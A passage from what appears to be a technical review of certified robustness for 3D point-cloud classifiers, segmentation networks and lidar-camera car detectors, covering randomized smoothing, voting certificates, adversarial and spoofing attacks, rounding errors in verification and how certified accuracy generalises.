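| Adding a stray point at twice the furthest distance | All other points move to about half their distance from the centre | Not with a certificate for one addition |

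Voting schemes can avoid the problem by treating normalisation as part of the base classifier. PointCert would divide the raw points into parts and normalise each part separately, so a deleted point would still affect only one part. Smoothing would add noise to the raw coordinates, so its radius would be in metres. A verifier like 3DCertify would have to bound the possible centres and scales, much as 3DVerifier bounds the matrix of a T-Net.

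Resampling to a fixed number of points causes another mismatch. If an object has 200 points and the system repeats them to fill 1,024 inputs, each raw point appears about five times. Losing one raw point then removes about five inputs, more than a certificate for four deletions covers. Furthest point sampling can amplify a deletion even more because each point it selects depends on those already selected.

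### How large is the scanner's own error?

An l∞ distance of 0.01 means 2.4 centimetres for a car whose furthest point is 2.4 metres from its centre, but only 9 millimetres for a pedestrian whose furthest point is 0.9 metres from the centre. The same certificate therefore allows a much smaller scanner error on the pedestrian.

ModelNet40-E, the benchmark of simulated scanner noise, shows roughly how much noise a certificate would have to cover. In its lightest setting, points on surfaces facing the scanner have a random error of roughly 0.003 to 0.007, for an object in a cube of side 1. Over 1,024 points this adds up to an l2 distance of about 0.10 to 0.22, while 3DeformRS certified average radii of 0.07 to 0.10. Alonso and colleagues found that this setting lowered PointNet's accuracy from 88.9 to 65.1 percent.

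The setting also replaces 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the points with random ones, or about 5 to 15 of 1,024. A real scan can contain both kinds of error at once, but PointCert suits only the replaced points. Smoothing suits only the slight movement, because a single replaced point may land 0.5 away, which is more than the whole radius.

### Certifying a label for every point

3DCertify had proved part labels robust one point at a time for a small PointNet. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) introduced SegCertify, which certified thousands of labels together for PointNet++.

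Treating the complete labelling as one class does not work, because a single unstable point can prevent any labelling from reaching a majority. Certifying each point separately lets errors accumulate. With an error probability of 0.001 per point, a cloud of 2,048 points could have about two false certificates on average.

SegCertify abstains on a point unless its most common label has a share above a threshold τ. All remaining points get the same radius,

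R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ).

To decide which points pass, it calculates how likely each point's votes would be if the true share were only τ. It then applies the Holm correction, which sorts these probabilities from smallest to largest and compares them with α/N, α/(N − 1) and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the probability of even one false certificate in the cloud below α, which was 0.001 in the experiments.

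With this correction, 1,000 votes cannot certify anything at a threshold of 0.99, even if they are unanimous. If the true share is 0.99, all 1,000 votes agree with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, which is far above the first limit of 0.001/2,048, or about 0.0000005. Fischer and colleagues used 10,000 samples at this threshold.

The tests used 100 objects from ShapeNet with noise of σ = 0.25. The percentages are averages over all points, and "correct" means both correctly labelled and certified.

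| Threshold τ | Radius R | Correct, coordinates only | Abstained | Correct, with surface normals | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 62% | 32% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.85 | 0.26 | 52% | 44% | 71% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 41% | 56% | 62% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 20% | 78% | 39% | 60% |

An ordinary network labelled 90 percent of the points correctly from coordinates alone. Surface normals, which give the direction the surface faces at each point, helped a great deal, but neither the noise nor the adversary changed them. Software usually estimates a scan's normals from neighbouring points, so moving the points also changes the normals. The results for coordinates alone are therefore the better guide to scanned data.

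Fischer and colleagues added the noise after centring and scaling, so these certificates do not cover changes to that normalisation. On the 2.4-metre car, σ = 0.25 would move points by about 60 centimetres along each axis. A point can easily end up on a different part of the object. The paper gives this as a reason why point clouds did worse than images. Certifying each object took 54 seconds with 1,000 samples and about 497 seconds with 10,000.

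In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) avoid most of this computation by using networks whose weights limit how much the output can change when the input changes. They report certificates fast enough for real-time use, but for street photographs rather than point clouds.

### Certifying a detector with a camera and a laser scanner

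A majority vote doesn't work for the numbers in a detector's output, such as the position of a box. Median smoothing runs the detector on many noisy copies of the input and takes the median of each number. If the input moves by half a standard deviation of the noise, the new median must lie between the old 31st and 69th percentiles. These percentiles come from the same worst case as the Gaussian radius, with Φ(−0.5) = 0.31.

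Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, extended median smoothing to detectors that combine a camera image with a point cloud. Each sensor gets its own noise level. If the image changes by an l2 distance M_x and the point cloud by M_p, the combined shift in standard deviations is

√( (M_x/σ_x)² + (M_p/σ_p)² ).

COMMIT certifies a detector against changes in the angle or distance of the car in front. It splits the range of angles or distances into small steps, bounds how much the image and the point cloud can change within a step, and takes the worst percentile over all steps. Rotations of up to 30 degrees either way require 600 steps of 0.1 degrees with 1,000 noisy inputs each, or 600,000 runs of the detector for one scene. The certificates hold with 95 percent confidence.

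One certificate guarantees that the detector finds the car with a confidence of at least 0.8. Another guarantees a minimum overlap between the predicted box and the true one, measured as the volume they share divided by their combined volume. A threshold of 0.5 is fairly lenient, because for a car 4 metres long, a box of the right size and direction can be off by 1.3 metres along the car's length and still pass.

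In CARLA, a driving simulator, Huang and colleagues tested four detectors on 62 scenes for each kind of change. All four found every car in the unaltered scenes. The table gives the percentage of scenes with a certificate, written as detection / box overlap.

| Detector | Sensors | Rotation, ±10° | Rotation, ±30° | Distance, 10 to 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8 / 0 | 75.8 / 0 | 27.4 / 0 |
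| SECOND | Laser scanner | 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 88.7 / 100 | 50.0 / 53.2 | 61.3 / 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The paper concludes that detectors with both sensors are more robust, which is true of CLOCs in most tests. FocalsConv, however, did no better than the camera alone on changes of distance. CLOCs also did worse than SECOND for rotations of up to 20 degrees, where it had certified boxes in 69.4 percent of scenes and SECOND had them in all scenes. At 25 degrees, CLOCs had certified boxes in 67.7 percent of scenes and SECOND had them in none.

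SECOND's zeros for detection are also less serious than they look, because its boxes were certifiably accurate in every scene at 10 degrees. The noise had apparently pushed its confidence below 0.8. According to Chandorkar and colleagues, planning software typically accepts detections with a confidence as low as 0.10 or 0.15, so it might still have accepted SECOND's detections of the car.

COMMIT's guarantee assumes that, within a small enough step, the image and the point cloud never change by more than they do at the ends of the step. The paper checks this assumption by experiment but does not prove it. A thin object could violate it. For example, an antenna 2 metres from the car's centre moves 3.5 millimetres when the car turns by 0.1 degrees. If the antenna is 3 millimetres wide, an idealised laser beam can miss it at both ends of the step but hit it in between, making the measured point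 jump by metres.

Running the smoothed detector on the road would also take much more computation. In the original work on median smoothing, one detection took 2,000 runs of the network, according to *LipSSD* (2026). At that rate, a scanner that delivers ten scans a second would need 20,000 runs a second. For comparison, Han and colleagues redesigned two detectors to save time and memory and reduced the average running time by 14.4 percent.

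No certified detector for laser scans alone seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The certified detectors that *LipSSD* reviews all work on images, including one that finds runways in pictures of 128 × 128 pixels. *LipSSD* limits how fast a detector's output can change as its input changes, but does not provide certificates.

### Detectors under attack

Without certificates, the best evidence about current detectors comes from attacks. Chandorkar and colleagues attacked four detectors, two that divide the scene into voxels and two that divide it into pillars (vertical columns). The table shows the relative loss of average precision, a score that accounts for missed objects and false alarms, for cars in the nuScenes driving dataset. Each attack has its own limits on the change, so the figures are easier to compare within columns of the table than between them.

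| Detector | Cells | Adding points | Deleting points | Moving points | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Pillars | 85.4% | 25.9% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| PillarNeSt | Pillars | 32.2% | 24.6% | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| CenterPoint | Voxels | 3.9% | 15.1% | 65.5% | −0.1% |
| FocalFormer3D | Voxels | 7.8% | 20.6% | 38.9% | 0.3% |

No detector was robust to every kind of change. The pillar detectors were more robust to moved points, perhaps because a point can move up or down without leaving its pillar, but added points greatly reduced their performance. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, moving points reduced the two voxel detectors' precision by more than 80 percent. Nearby objects, which have many more points, were about as vulnerable to this attack as distant ones.

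The attacks mostly made objects disappear instead of changing their class, a failure that a certificate for a classifier's label does not address. The paper also describes the detectors as robust to black-box attacks, but it reports testing only one, and a better search might succeed.

### Spoofed laser returns

An attacker can change a vehicle's laser scan without access to its computer. A device near the road can record the scanner's pulses and send back false ones after a chosen delay, which makes the scanner report points at false distances. According to *Shadow-Catcher* (2020), an early attack of this kind placed ten points up to 12 metres in front of the scanner. *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) assumes an attacker who can place up to 200 points within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees. That angle covers the back of a 1.8-metre-wide car from about 10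 metres away.

The removal attack hides a real car by making its points appear outside its box. For a classifier that receives the cropped object, this amounts to deleting up to 200 points. PointCert certified no more than 200 deletions, even with a unanimous vote, on clouds of 10,000 points each. A distant car may return fewer than 200 points, in which case the attacker can remove them all and no certificate is possible.

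More powerful attacks remove everything within a frustum, a wedge of space that widens with distance from the scanner. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) notes that these attacks need to cover a large area, which can overheat the attacker's hardware, and that attacks on individual points are more efficient but weaker.

Some defences use the physics of scanning to detect fake objects. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) found that a few fake points could fool three types of detector, even though a real car would have returned more points or been blocked by something in front of it. Its defence, CARLO, checks for such contradictions, but *Shadow-Catcher* reports that it is not robust for small objects such as pedestrians and cyclists. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compared consecutive scans instead and caught more than 85 percent of fake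 objects, with false alarms in under 10 percent of cases. These rates were measured on particular attacks, and an attacker who knows how a defence works may be able to evade it, as happened with DUP-Net.

The same physics could help a proof, because a false return still lies in the direction of a laser beam. The attacker therefore chooses one distance per beam rather than three coordinates per point. A certificate for arbitrary modified points also covers this attacker, but one designed for beams might guarantee robustness to more false returns.

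### Proofs and rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed program rounds after every operation. Suppose the toy lamp's head computes its score as

(u + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 − 0.5.

In exact arithmetic this equals u − 0.5, or 0.4 for the lamp. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, the representable numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so the computer rounds 16,777,216.9 down to 16,777,216. The score becomes −0.5, and the program returns "table". A proof in exact arithmetic would certify "lamp" for one deletion, although the program mislabels even the original cloud.

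Ordinary networks are less extreme, but Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that the problem can occur in practice. They found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims for a trained image network. They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier produce wrong results.

A verifier can stay sound by allowing for the largest possible rounding error. Adding 1,024 products in single precision can produce an error of up to about 0.00006 times the sum of their absolute values. The verifier would carry these errors through all layers and certify an input only if the correct class's lead exceeds the total. The error bound should hold for any order of addition, because processors may add in different orders.

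PointCert counts labels the program has returned, so rounding matters only if the same part can get a different label on another run or another machine. Gaussian smoothing is more vulnerable to rounding because its proof assumes exact noise, while a computer adds rounded noise to rounded coordinates. A base classifier could in principle use the last digits to identify which cloud the noisy copy came from.

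### From test objects to new ones

Each certificate applies to one input, so certified accuracy on a test set only estimates how often the method will succeed on new inputs. If the method certifies 95 of 100 randomly chosen objects, the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval for the true share is 88.7 to 98.4 percent. If it certified the same share of all 2,468 ModelNet40 test objects, the interval would narrow to roughly 94 to 96 percent.

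These intervals assume that new objects come from the same source as the test objects and that the test objects are independent. COMMIT certified CLOCs' boxes in 33 of 62 scenes for rotations of up to 30 degrees, which gives an interval of roughly 40 to 66 percent. But the scenes came from only 15 places in one simulated town, varying in car colours and surroundings, so the real uncertainty is larger. The intervals also don't account for the move from drawn shapes to scans, which sharply lowered PointNet's accuracy in the test by Uy and colleagues.

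A system could instead compute a certificate for every object it encounters. Even if the cloud it receives, x′, has already been altered, the certificate is useful as long as the distance is the same in both directions. If x′ has a certificate for size r and the attacker changed at most r points, the original cloud x is in the certified set, so the classifier gives both the same label. If the attacker deleted points, the system needs a certificate for additions, because recovering x means adding the missing points. PointCert can provide one in about half a second per cloud. The label may still be wrong, because the classifier may mislabel x itself.
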